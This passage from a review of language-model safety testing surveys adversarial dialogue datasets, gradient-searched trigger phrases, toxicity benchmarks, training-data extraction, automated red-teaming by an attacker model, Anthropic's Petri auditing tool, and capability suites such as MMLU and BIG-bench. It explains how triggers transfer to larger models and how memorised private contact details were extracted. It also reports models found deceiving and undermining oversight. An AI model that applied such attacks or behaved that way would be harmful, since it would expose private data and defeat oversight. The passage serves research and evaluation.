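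Most of the safety came from a separate classifier, which Xu and colleagues pointed out anyone who downloads an open model can ignore or remove. Without it, BlenderBot would return to giving safe replies 55% of the time. They therefore tried training the bot itself to change the subject, but the best such version reached only 78.3%. Training could also make a bot less safe. A smaller model that they had trained to write in a chosen style gave safe replies 60.0% of the time when set to "calm" and 21.1% when set to "hostile", and a malicious user with the weights could choose "hostile".

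It was also unclear what counted as "safe". The annotators who labelled the dataset's messages as offensive or safe agreed only moderately (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They were all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers warned that requiring several people to agree could hide offence to minority groups. Xu and colleagues asked whether a 3.4% failure rate under attack was acceptable for deployment, but did not answer the question.

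### A framework for release

In July 2021 some of the same researchers, with colleagues from universities and elsewhere, took up the question of release. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, began by separating three kinds of harm:

- The instigator, or Tay, effect: the bot produces harmful content itself.
- The yea-sayer effect, which they also named after ELIZA, an early chatbot that echoed its users: the bot agrees with something hateful or otherwise responds badly to it.
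- The impostor effect: the bot gives unsafe advice in a situation such as a medical emergency.

They then proposed a framework of eight steps for researchers to take before releasing a conversational model. Researchers should state the intended use and the likely audience, imagine the possible harms and benefits, and test for them. They should also consult people outside the team, set policies on access, tell users about the model's limits, and give them a way to report problems. To help researchers imagine the possible effects, the framework included the question "How would a science fiction author turn your research into a dystopian story?"

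Two hypothetical cases showed how the answers could affect a release. A team publishing a model's weights might use a restrictive licence, give access only on request, or release the model in stages, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. A team putting only a demonstration online could limit it to a small group of adults and withdraw access if a new danger appeared. The second team would have much more control because it would keep the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 but not with GPT-2.

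The framework came with software for some of the testing. One set of tests automatically gave a model 180 inputs in each of four settings, from friendly chat to the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test, and checked the replies using a list of offensive words and one or two classifiers. A second set used human judges.

The automatic tests were convenient but missed many offensive messages. At least one tool flagged 23% of BlenderBot's replies to the adversarial inputs, whereas human judges in the 2020 study had found 45% unsafe on the same test. On a labelled sample of adversarial dialogue, the word list caught only 7% of the offensive messages and the best classifier caught 49%. Some bots appeared safer under deliberate attack than when they received plainly abusive messages, possibly because the tools missed subtler offence. Dinan and colleagues therefore told users to read the replies and not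 rely on the scores.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. The test for the yea-sayer effect presented each insulting generalisation in three phrasings with nearly the same meaning. A sentiment-analysis tool rated BlenderBot's replies to all three the same only 46% of the time. A test with only one phrasing could therefore have passed or failed the bot largely by chance.

The framework brought testing closer to release decisions, but it wasn't binding. Dinan and colleagues wrote that it was not prescriptive and was not meant to block beneficial research "except in extreme circumstances". They did not say what score would count as extreme. This was reasonable given how unreliable the tests were, but it meant a research team could still release a model that did poorly on them. Safety worries sometimes stopped a release without such a framework. Google's researchers, for example,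 had cited them when they decided against a public demonstration of their chatbot Meena.

### Offence and severe harm

The human judges in this work decided whether a bot's reply to provocation was acceptable in a friendly conversation, not whether it would help someone do serious damage.

In one test conversation, a user talks about using a chemical to injure someone, and BlenderBot replies that this is a bad idea. The automatic tools correctly find nothing offensive in the reply, but the exchange does not show whether BlenderBot knew anything that would have helped the user. An insulting refusal would have failed the test even though it gave no help. If a user had instead obtained accurate instructions by asking polite technical questions, the word list might not have flagged them.

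Of the problems this work addressed, the impostor effect came closest to severe harm. Dinan and colleagues cited an earlier study in which a voice assistant misunderstood a question about drinking alcohol while taking a strong painkiller, an error that could have killed the user. But they knew of no open-source tools for detecting such situations in conversations with bots, so their software did not test for them. Bad medical advice is also dangerous because the bot is incompetent, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that people could misuse.

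The tests by Facebook's researchers suited offensive language, the failure that had actually occurred. Their bot struggled to hold a sensible conversation, so it would be unfair to blame them for not testing its knowledge of weapons.

### Public contests since 2023

Red-teaming later became a public competition again, as it had been for Ruef and colleagues' programmers. In August 2023 more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, competed for points by attacking language models from several leading companies. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of filters and make its chatbot, Claude, answer questions about chemical weapons. The focus had by then moved from offensive language to severe harm, but Anthropic's contest was still mainly a test of safeguards. Winning showed that the filters could fail, but the contest did not measure how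 far the answers would take someone towards a weapon.

### The six features in the dialogue work

Elicitation was the most developed of the six features. The 2019 loop rewarded people for finding new attacks, and Xu and colleagues measured how much instructions, practice and longer conversations helped. Anthropic's crowdworker study of 2022 continued this line of work. However, none of the attackers tried to elicit a useful criminal skill from a model, so the methods were stronger than their purpose required.

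The threat model was limited to a user who wants to make a bot say something vile, and it did not trace harm beyond the bot's reply. The studies did not compare what that user could do with and without the model. Such a comparison would have made little sense, because the harm was the bot's own behaviour. The 2019 study had a control group, but used it to compare two ways of collecting training data, not people with and without a model.

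The 2021 framework tied testing to release more explicitly than most of the misuse studies had, but only as advice, and it set no threshold. The crowdworkers came from outside Facebook, but they were not independent testers in the sense Shevlane and colleagues later meant, because Facebook's researchers chose the task, paid for the work and decided what to publish.

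## Automated red-teaming, 2019 to early 2022

Facebook's crowdworkers wrote their attacks by hand, so the variety of attacks depended on how many people the researchers could pay and what those people thought of. Meanwhile, other researchers used computers to search for attacks or to sift through more output than people could read. In February 2022, DeepMind combined these two methods by having one language model question another.

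### Trigger phrases

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a model's own weights to search automatically for short phrases, and found some that made the model fail regardless of the text that followed.

The search starts from a dummy phrase, such as "the" repeated several times, and a quantity called the loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the output the attacker wants. A language model represents each word fragment as a list of numbers. The program calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. It can then estimate the effect of replacing a fragment e with another fragment e′ as

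(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. The program tries the replacements with the lowest estimates, keeps the ones that work best, and repeats this for every position in the phrase.

For GPT-2, the researchers wrote 30 racist statements as examples of the output they wanted. They ran the search on the smallest GPT-2 model and got a nonsensical phrase of six fragments. Of the 100 resulting outputs they read, 98% were about race or otherwise offensive, and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. As a control, they prompted the model with only the word in the phrase that named a racial group, and just 2% of those outputs were explicitly racist.

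The same phrase worked on the next larger GPT-2, which had 345 million parameters by OpenAI's original count. With it, 58% of that model's outputs were explicitly racist, even though the search for the phrase had never used that model. An attacker could therefore develop a phrase on a small public model and try it on a larger one available only through an API, and anyone could copy the phrase without the skill needed to find it.

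The experiment was less informative about harm, because someone who pastes nonsense into a model to get racist text could write such text themselves. Perez and colleagues also objected that unintelligible phrases did not reveal how a model systematically fails. They wanted attacks in natural language, which real users might type.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, studied how often models produced toxic text when given the start of an ordinary sentence. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Gokaslan and Cohen had collected to imitate GPT-2's training data, choosing a quarter from each of four levels of toxicity. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts were not toxic themselves.

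For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 word fragments. The researchers scored them with Perspective, a widely used tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They reported two figures:

- the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts
- the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more

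Both figures describe a model's worst output over repeated samples. The worst output matters for a product with many users, because one vile reply can do damage even if the other 24 are harmless. It also matters for misuse, because a malicious user can keep the one output that works.

GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the non-toxic prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. The smallest GPT-2 had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters but scored almost the same, at 48% and 88%. The researchers suspected that the two models scored alike because their training data was similar.

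A figure of 50% means that half of the non-toxic prompts led GPT-3 to produce at least one toxic reply in 25 samples, not that half of its replies were toxic. If every non-toxic prompt had the same probability p of a toxic continuation, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which gives p of about 2.7%. Some prompts were much riskier than others, so the average rate must have been somewhat higher. The share of prompts with at least one toxic reply also rises with the number of samples.

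Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. When they blocked a list of offensive words, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced toxic text at least once fell only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Steering the model with a classifier as it wrote reduced it to 17%, but this method was slow, so the researchers drew only 10 samples per prompt, giving it fewer chances to produce toxic text than the other methods.

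The scores also depended on Perspective's accuracy. The researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs, and such tools tend to overestimate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions minorities. Taking the highest of 25 scores makes the overestimation worse, because it also picks out the tool's largest overestimates.

Developers soon adopted the dataset for testing their own models. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's text closely followed that of the prompt. It also warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for applications, a figure that resembles a threshold, although no decision depended on it.

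### Extracting GPT-2's training data

In December 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues from Google, OpenAI and several universities showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that people could get a model to reproduce parts of its training data word for word. They specified a threat model in which the attacker could send text to a model and see the probabilities it gave to words, but could not inspect its weights. The attacker wanted as much memorised text as possible, preferably text that appeared in very few training documents. The researchers chose GPT-2 as the target because both the model and the web pages it had learned from were public, so the attack would expose little that was secret.

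The researchers began the attack by sampling 600,000 passages from the full GPT-2. They generated a third with an empty prompt, a third with settings that made the opening words more varied, and a third with a few words from the web as a prompt. They then had to find the memorised passages. Low perplexity is an obvious sign, because a model usually assigns high probability to text it has memorised. But text that repeated the same phrase over and over also had low perplexity.

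They therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity on a passage with a second measure of how predictable the passage was. One such measure was the passage's compressed size under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text has low perplexity but also compresses well, so a passage with low perplexity that zlib can't compress much was probably in GPT-2's training data.

The researchers chose 1,800 passages from the top of their rankings, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised. The best combination of sampling and ranking yielded 67 memorised passages from 100 candidates. Of the 604, 46 named private individuals and 16 contained private individuals' contact details.

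Larger models memorised more. One test prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the beginnings of web addresses that occurred repeatedly in a single training document. In 10,000 attempts, the full model produced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest model produced none. By contrast, GPT-3 and the smallest GPT-2 had scored much the same on toxicity. A developer could not assume that a clean result for one model would hold for its larger successor.

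The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Given the first digits of pi, GPT-2 continued correctly for 25 digits. With "pi is" in front of them, it got 799 right. The model was the same in both cases, so a tester who tried only the first prompt would have underestimated its memory by a factor of about 30. This clearly shows why elicitation matters, and it concerns a capability rather than the politeness of the model's output.

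Carlini and colleagues therefore described their count as a very loose lower bound. They recommended that developers audit their models for memorisation with similar attacks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calculates that they had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. It attributes much of the shortfall to researchers being unable to verify all the training data that earlier attacks had recovered.

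### DeepMind's automated red team

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They turned Gopher into a chatbot with a hand-written prompt, and used a second copy of Gopher as the attacker. The test had three steps:

1. The attacking model writes a question, x.
2. The chatbot writes a reply, y.
3. A classifier estimates the probability r(x, y) that the reply is offensive, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.5.

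The classifier was a smaller Gopher model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. They used four methods to write the questions, and the later ones built on the results of the first.

In zero-shot generation, the attacking model continued a prompt that introduced a list of questions to ask someone. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way. They had not asked for provocative ones, and most were small talk about work, family or hobbies.

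In stochastic few-shot generation, the researchers added five of the earlier questions to the prompt as examples. They drew these at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the score of the question's reply and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.

**Supervised learning.** They fine-tuned the attacking model on the zero-shot questions that had led to offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like those.

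The attacking model wrote new questions, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase the reward for each question. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. This is about 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%.

Reinforcement learning has a known weakness here. If one question reliably earns a high reward, the model can earn the most by asking it every time. The researchers therefore penalised the attacking model for drifting away from its starting point, the model they had trained by supervised learning. They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

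KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) is the probability the attacking model now gives to w as the next word, and q(w) is the probability the starting model gave it. The sum is zero if nothing has changed. A word whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% adds about 2 to it. The training then minimised

α × KL + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss).

A high α keeps the questions close to ordinary text, and a low α lets the model pursue offensive replies more freely.

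### Difficulty against diversity

The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions, or 3.7%. The other methods provoked offensive replies more often, but their questions were more alike. The last column below shows how varied the questions were, measured as the percentage of their three-word sequences that were unique.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
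|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Facebook's crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With α at 0.3, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacking model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot tended to answer badly. A developer would want to know about this failure, but asking about it thousands of times mostly finds the same failure again, and the attack might be much less effective once it was fixed.

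Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) found a similar pattern in *No Offense Taken*, where they used a GPT-2 model to question Facebook's BlenderBot. The rate of offensive replies rose from 1.67% with zero-shot questions to 68.91% with their most successful reinforcement learning model. Although they too had used a KL penalty, 83% of that model's questions contained the same sexual word.

A high failure rate is useful for simulating a determined attacker, who needs only one approach that works, but varied questions are better for finding different kinds of failure. The zero-shot questions were the most useful for this, despite their low success rate. Perez and colleagues grouped those that had led to offensive replies into 100 clusters by wording, which showed, for example, that the chatbot went along with questions about what it would do if there were no consequences. They could also trace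 some replies to the training data. One offensive joke appeared there 546 times, so the developers could remove it before training another model.

Crowdworkers were still useful alongside automation because the two approaches tested different situations. More than a third of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, whereas nearly all the zero-shot questions were innocent. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most strongly associated with offence, 37 did not occur in Facebook's dataset.

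The researchers also looked for harms other than offensive language. They checked the same 500,000 replies for runs of 13 words from the training data and found them in 1,709. They then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave numbers in 3,206 replies. Some of the numbers belonged to real people, and in one case the chatbot presented a hospital's number as its own. To set up a new test, the researchers had to change just the prompt and the detection method, and finding a prompt usually took only a few minutes.

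### What zero failures would prove

Suppose the chatbot had given no harmful replies in 500,000 independent tests. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is 500,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tests would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than about 6 in a million. A service that answered 10 million similar questions a day could still give up to about 60 harmful replies daily.

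The bound would also apply only to questions like those in the test, as Perez and colleagues acknowledged. In their own results, the same chatbot failed 3.7% of the time on one set of questions and 42.3% on another. Questions in actual use can differ from those in the test because attackers choose their own, and some users ask about topics the attacking model tends not to write about.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier detects every harmful reply. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to 6/s in a million, or 12 in a million if it detects half. If it cannot recognise some type of harm, finding no harmful replies gives no bound on that harm. A classifier for hate speech, for instance, will not detect misinformation.

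DeepMind's classifier was right about 84.5% of the time on Facebook's data, but it was too quick to label opening messages offensive. This was because people had always spoken first in Facebook's conversations and had been offensive more often than the bots. To correct for this when classifying the generated questions, the researchers put "Hello" in front of each one, which reduced the share flagged as offensive by a factor of 3.5.

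False alarms are also a problem, as they were for detectors of machine-written text. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, these errors would account for nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 flags, so people would have to check each flagged reply before treating it as a failure.

Suitable test questions and a reliable classifier are both harder to obtain for severe harm than for offensive language. To test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, the questions would have to come from someone who knew what to ask, because half a million casual questions would reveal almost nothing. The classifier would also have to distinguish accurate instructions from plausible but wrong ones.

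### Attackers, defenders and more advanced systems

Perez and colleagues warned in the paper's closing discussion that outsiders could use the same method to attack commercial models on a large scale. An attacker needs only one success, may look for a harm the developer never considered, and can often reuse an attack that worked on another model. But developers can test as much as their computers allow, while a commercial service usually limits how many requests a customer can send. Developers can also inspect the weights and training data, and fix problems before release.

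The discussion concerned the language models of the time, but in an accompanying post on DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues wrote that the approach could help discover "hypothesized harms from advanced machine learning systems" before those harms occurred. Their examples were inner misalignment, in which training leaves a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended, and failures of objective robustness, in which a model remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

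These harms, like offensive replies, concern what Shevlane and colleagues later called a model's propensity to cause harm, as distinct from its dangerous capabilities. DeepMind therefore expected automated red-teaming to extend to much more serious behaviour, but the post does not mention using it to measure dangerous capabilities.

### Automated auditing since 2025

Researchers have since developed the method largely in that direction, including by having models write whole evaluations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that uses AI agents, models that can take a series of actions, to examine other models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, and an agent tests the target model over many turns with simulated users and tools. The software then scores and summarises the target's behaviour. In a trial with 14 leading models and 111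 instructions, Anthropic elicited deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found problems with every model, including its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder, Petri had already been used to evaluate Claude models and in a joint exercise with OpenAI.

As in DeepMind's arrangement, one model provokes, another responds and an automated judge assesses the responses. The simulated tools are an important addition because they let the target take actions as well as talk. But the results still depend on which situations the researchers think to describe and on what the judge can detect. Cooperation with a simulated criminal shows that the target is willing to help, but a separate test would be needed to establish whether its help was any good.

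### The six features in the automated work

Elicitation was much stronger here than in most of the misuse studies. Researchers searched through possible phrases, drew repeated samples or trained a model to attack, rather than trying a prompt once or twice. Except for memorisation, though, they mostly elicited bad behaviour rather than skill.

Carlini and colleagues had the clearest threat model, since they specified both the attacker's access and aim. They also came closest to asking what the model added to an attacker's existing abilities. Nearly all the text they extracted was available through a web search, so GPT-2 gave an attacker little new except some pages that had since disappeared from the web. A model trained on private emails would be very different. The other projects did not compare their results with what an attacker could do without the model, and Gehman and colleagues did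 not assume an attacker at all.

None of the four projects set a threshold or tied its results to a decision about model release. The work on triggers and toxicity came from researchers outside OpenAI, while the extraction study included OpenAI staff and relied on the company to check its results. DeepMind tested its own chatbot, but Perez and colleagues suggested that developers could lift their usage limits for outside red teams.

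## Broad capability suites: MMLU and BIG-bench, 2020 to 2022

While red-teamers looked for particular failures, such as insults or leaked phone numbers, other researchers built capability suites to chart everything the new language models could do. The results came to matter for safety mainly because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger.

### MMLU

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for one task and then tested it on that task. GPT-3 could attempt almost any task after a few examples in its prompt, so testing it on one task measured little of what it could do. Existing collections of tests also quickly became too easy. Models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, within a year. They roughly matched people on its harder successor about a year after its release. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring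 Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that models had been trained on a great deal of text about specialised subjects that hardly any test covered.

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and its creators estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 90%.

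GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, while its three smaller versions, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, so a novice could not have relied on that confidence to tell when an answer was wrong.

A low score on a test like MMLU is some evidence of safety, since a model that can only guess at college chemistry questions is unlikely to guide anyone through making a chemical weapon. The exams do not test practical work, so a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Scores later rose, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's MMLU score as 86.4%, close to the estimate for experts.

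Testing a model by prompting alone could also underestimate its abilities. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%, higher than GPT-3, which had about 16 times as many parameters.

### How BIG-bench worked

MMLU came from a small team and used one format, whereas BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, was an attempt to have the whole field write the test. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates Google's public BIG-bench repository to 15 January 2021. That year, the organisers invited anyone to submit a task, and other researchers reviewed the submissions. When the paper appeared in June 2022, the suite had 204 tasks from 444 authors at 132 institutions, as Hecate He (2022) reported for the AI news site Synced. The organisers called it a "living benchmark" and kept accepting tasks.

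SourcePulse's *BIG-bench by google* describes two kinds of task that contributors could write. Simple tasks are data files of questions and answers, while programmatic tasks are Python scripts that can run a longer exchange with the model and respond to its output. Running every task took a lot of compute, so the organisers also chose 24 for a smaller version, BIG-bench Lite, with a public leaderboard.

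Human experts also attempted the tasks to provide a baseline for comparison, and checked how the problems were constructed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some tasks evidently lacked this baseline, since *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that researchers who later selected the hardest tasks had to exclude those without human scores.

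The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and, from Google, the LaMDA dialogue models, sparse models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and later PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters. Testing several sizes from each model family let researchers plot scores against size.

### Steady and sudden improvement

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with model size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In practice, this meant scores stayed near chance up to some size and then rose well above it.

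| How scores changed with size | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily | 58 | Questions about facts in Wikidata, an online database |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Modified arithmetic |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 | English proverbs |
| No model beat guessing | 45 | Finding checkmate in one move |
| Too noisy, unrelated to size, or falling with size | 40 | TruthfulQA |

The arithmetic task involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models got almost everything wrong until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. About a third of the tasks showed such a jump. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped, and fewer jumps in mathematics than they expected.

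BIG-bench had its own measures of the two patterns, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names as linearity and breakthroughness. Linearity is high when scores rise reliably with size. Breakthroughness is high when most of the rise comes at once. If y is the score at each size, from smallest model to largest, breakthroughness is

(highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²),

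with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst.

Suppose five models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The range is 40 points and the typical step is 10, so breakthroughness, the range divided by the typical step, is 4. If they score 20, 21, 20, 21 and 60%, the range is the same but the typical step is 1, so breakthroughness is 40. But the measure can mislead. Scores of 20, 20, 20.1, 20 and 22% give a value of 20, five times that of the steady 40-point rise, even though a 2-point gain hardly matters.

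### Why sudden gains matter for safety

A developer that can predict a model's abilities from smaller versions can prepare safeguards before training it. But if an ability can appear without warning, a reassuring test result for one model is weak evidence about the next, and the developer may discover a dangerous skill only after the model is built or even released. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and producing harmful content among the possible risks of future models. *Predictability and Surprise*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, raised a similar concern.

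A negative result can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM without those changes, and at 540 billion parameters it did better than guessing.

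On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. A rule that requires safety tests only for models above a certain number of parameters could therefore miss a smaller, better-trained model.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number, and its chance p of getting each digit right rises steadily with the model's size. If the digits are independent, the model gets all five right with probability p⁵, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

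| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Multiple-choice scoring distorts results in another way. On a two-option question, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 49% to 51% goes from zero to full marks.

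Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, and so would appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. They also kept the original scoring but used many more questions, and found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-bench, two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two metrics, since common metrics will produce many of the jumps in any case. Their rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence. Its jumps on tasks scored by multiple choice disappeared when they applied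 the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Researchers also sometimes disagree on what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues show BIG-bench's periodic table task as a published example of a sudden gain, but Wei and colleagues list its improvement as steady.

### Replies to the objection

The BIG-bench paper had observed that a model's loss could improve smoothly while its accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues confirmed this on six tasks but did not think it accounted for the jumps. They also rescored three tasks requiring written answers with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied, in part, that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

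Later experiments provided better evidence against the mirage explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots MMLU scores against models' loss, which measures their error in predicting text, instead of against their size. Performance stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level and then improved, under both the Brier score and ordinary accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric, so whether a model acquires an ability may depend partly on chance. Together, these results make it hard to attribute all of BIG-bench's jumps to the metric, though neither shows that most of them were real.

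*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports an argument that the models' supposed new abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This matters for explaining the abilities but less for assessing misuse, because a working answer is equally useful to a criminal however the model produced it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the most important reply for safety. It argues that users often care about the nonlinear metric, and that researchers may find the smooth one only after the jump has happened. This seems right for many dangerous tasks. A program for breaking into a computer may need every step to work, so a user gains little from one that is 80% correct, and the p⁵ column describes the danger better than the count of wrong digits.

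The smooth metric is still useful as an early warning. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, the programming test from the Codex paper, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted a curve of the form

−average log(success rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants. The predictions were mostly accurate. But OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only for problems that every model can solve at least once in many attempts. Skills that small models never show are the ones most likely to surprise a developer, and this method cannot forecast them.

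Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of language models suddenly gaining abilities appeared to be mirages, but they did not rule out sudden gains. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further in its account of the paper and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about such gains. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that developers should measure partial progress, use large tests and still expect some surprises.

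### The tasks closest to safety

Some BIG-bench tasks dealt with subjects that safety researchers care about. Wei and colleagues' classification shows how mixed the results were.

| Subject | Task | With larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Misconceptions | Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Better than guessing, but unrelated to size |
| Social bias | BBQ Lite | One version improved steadily, another got worse |
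| Self-knowledge | Self-awareness | No better than guessing |
| Self-knowledge | Self-evaluation as a tutor | Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| Ethics | Simple ethical questions | Improved steadily |
| Alignment | Helpful, honest and harmless answers | No better than guessing |

As He reported, bias often grew with model size when the context was broad or ambiguous, but it could shrink when the context was narrow and clear, and a well-chosen prompt could reduce it. A single bias score would not have shown these differences.

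These tasks also mixed ability with behaviour. Telling a misconception from a fact takes some ability, but a model that can do so may still repeat the misconception to a user. A low score on the alignment task could mean that a model did not understand the questions, and a high score would not show that it acts on what it knows.

BIG-bench also had a persuasion task, called Convince Me. Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, so this task was closer than most to the later tests. It was a small part of a suite whose other tasks ranged from proverbs to sudoku.

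None of the 170 tasks in Wei and colleagues' four main groups has a name that refers to weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. The closest tasks cover ordinary science and programming, such as cryobiology in Spanish and finding bugs in code. A task with a harmless name could still contain a sensitive question, but nothing in the names suggests that contributors were trying to measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm.

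### The canary string and the leak into GPT-4

BIG-bench's questions and answers were public, so a developer using text from the web might accidentally train a model on them. The model could then recite answers instead of working them out. To prevent this, the organisers put a canary string, a long unique code, in the task files. Developers could search their training data for the string and delete every document that contained it. If a finished model could reproduce the string, that would suggest the filtering had failed.

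The system relied on developers knowing about the string and choosing to act on it, and nobody could enforce it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and it left the suite out of its results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test of 19 tasks in which GPT-4's base model, before it was trained as an assistant, recalled large parts of the code for several of them. These included Convince Me and a task on social bias, so some of the material most relevant to safety had leaked into the training data.

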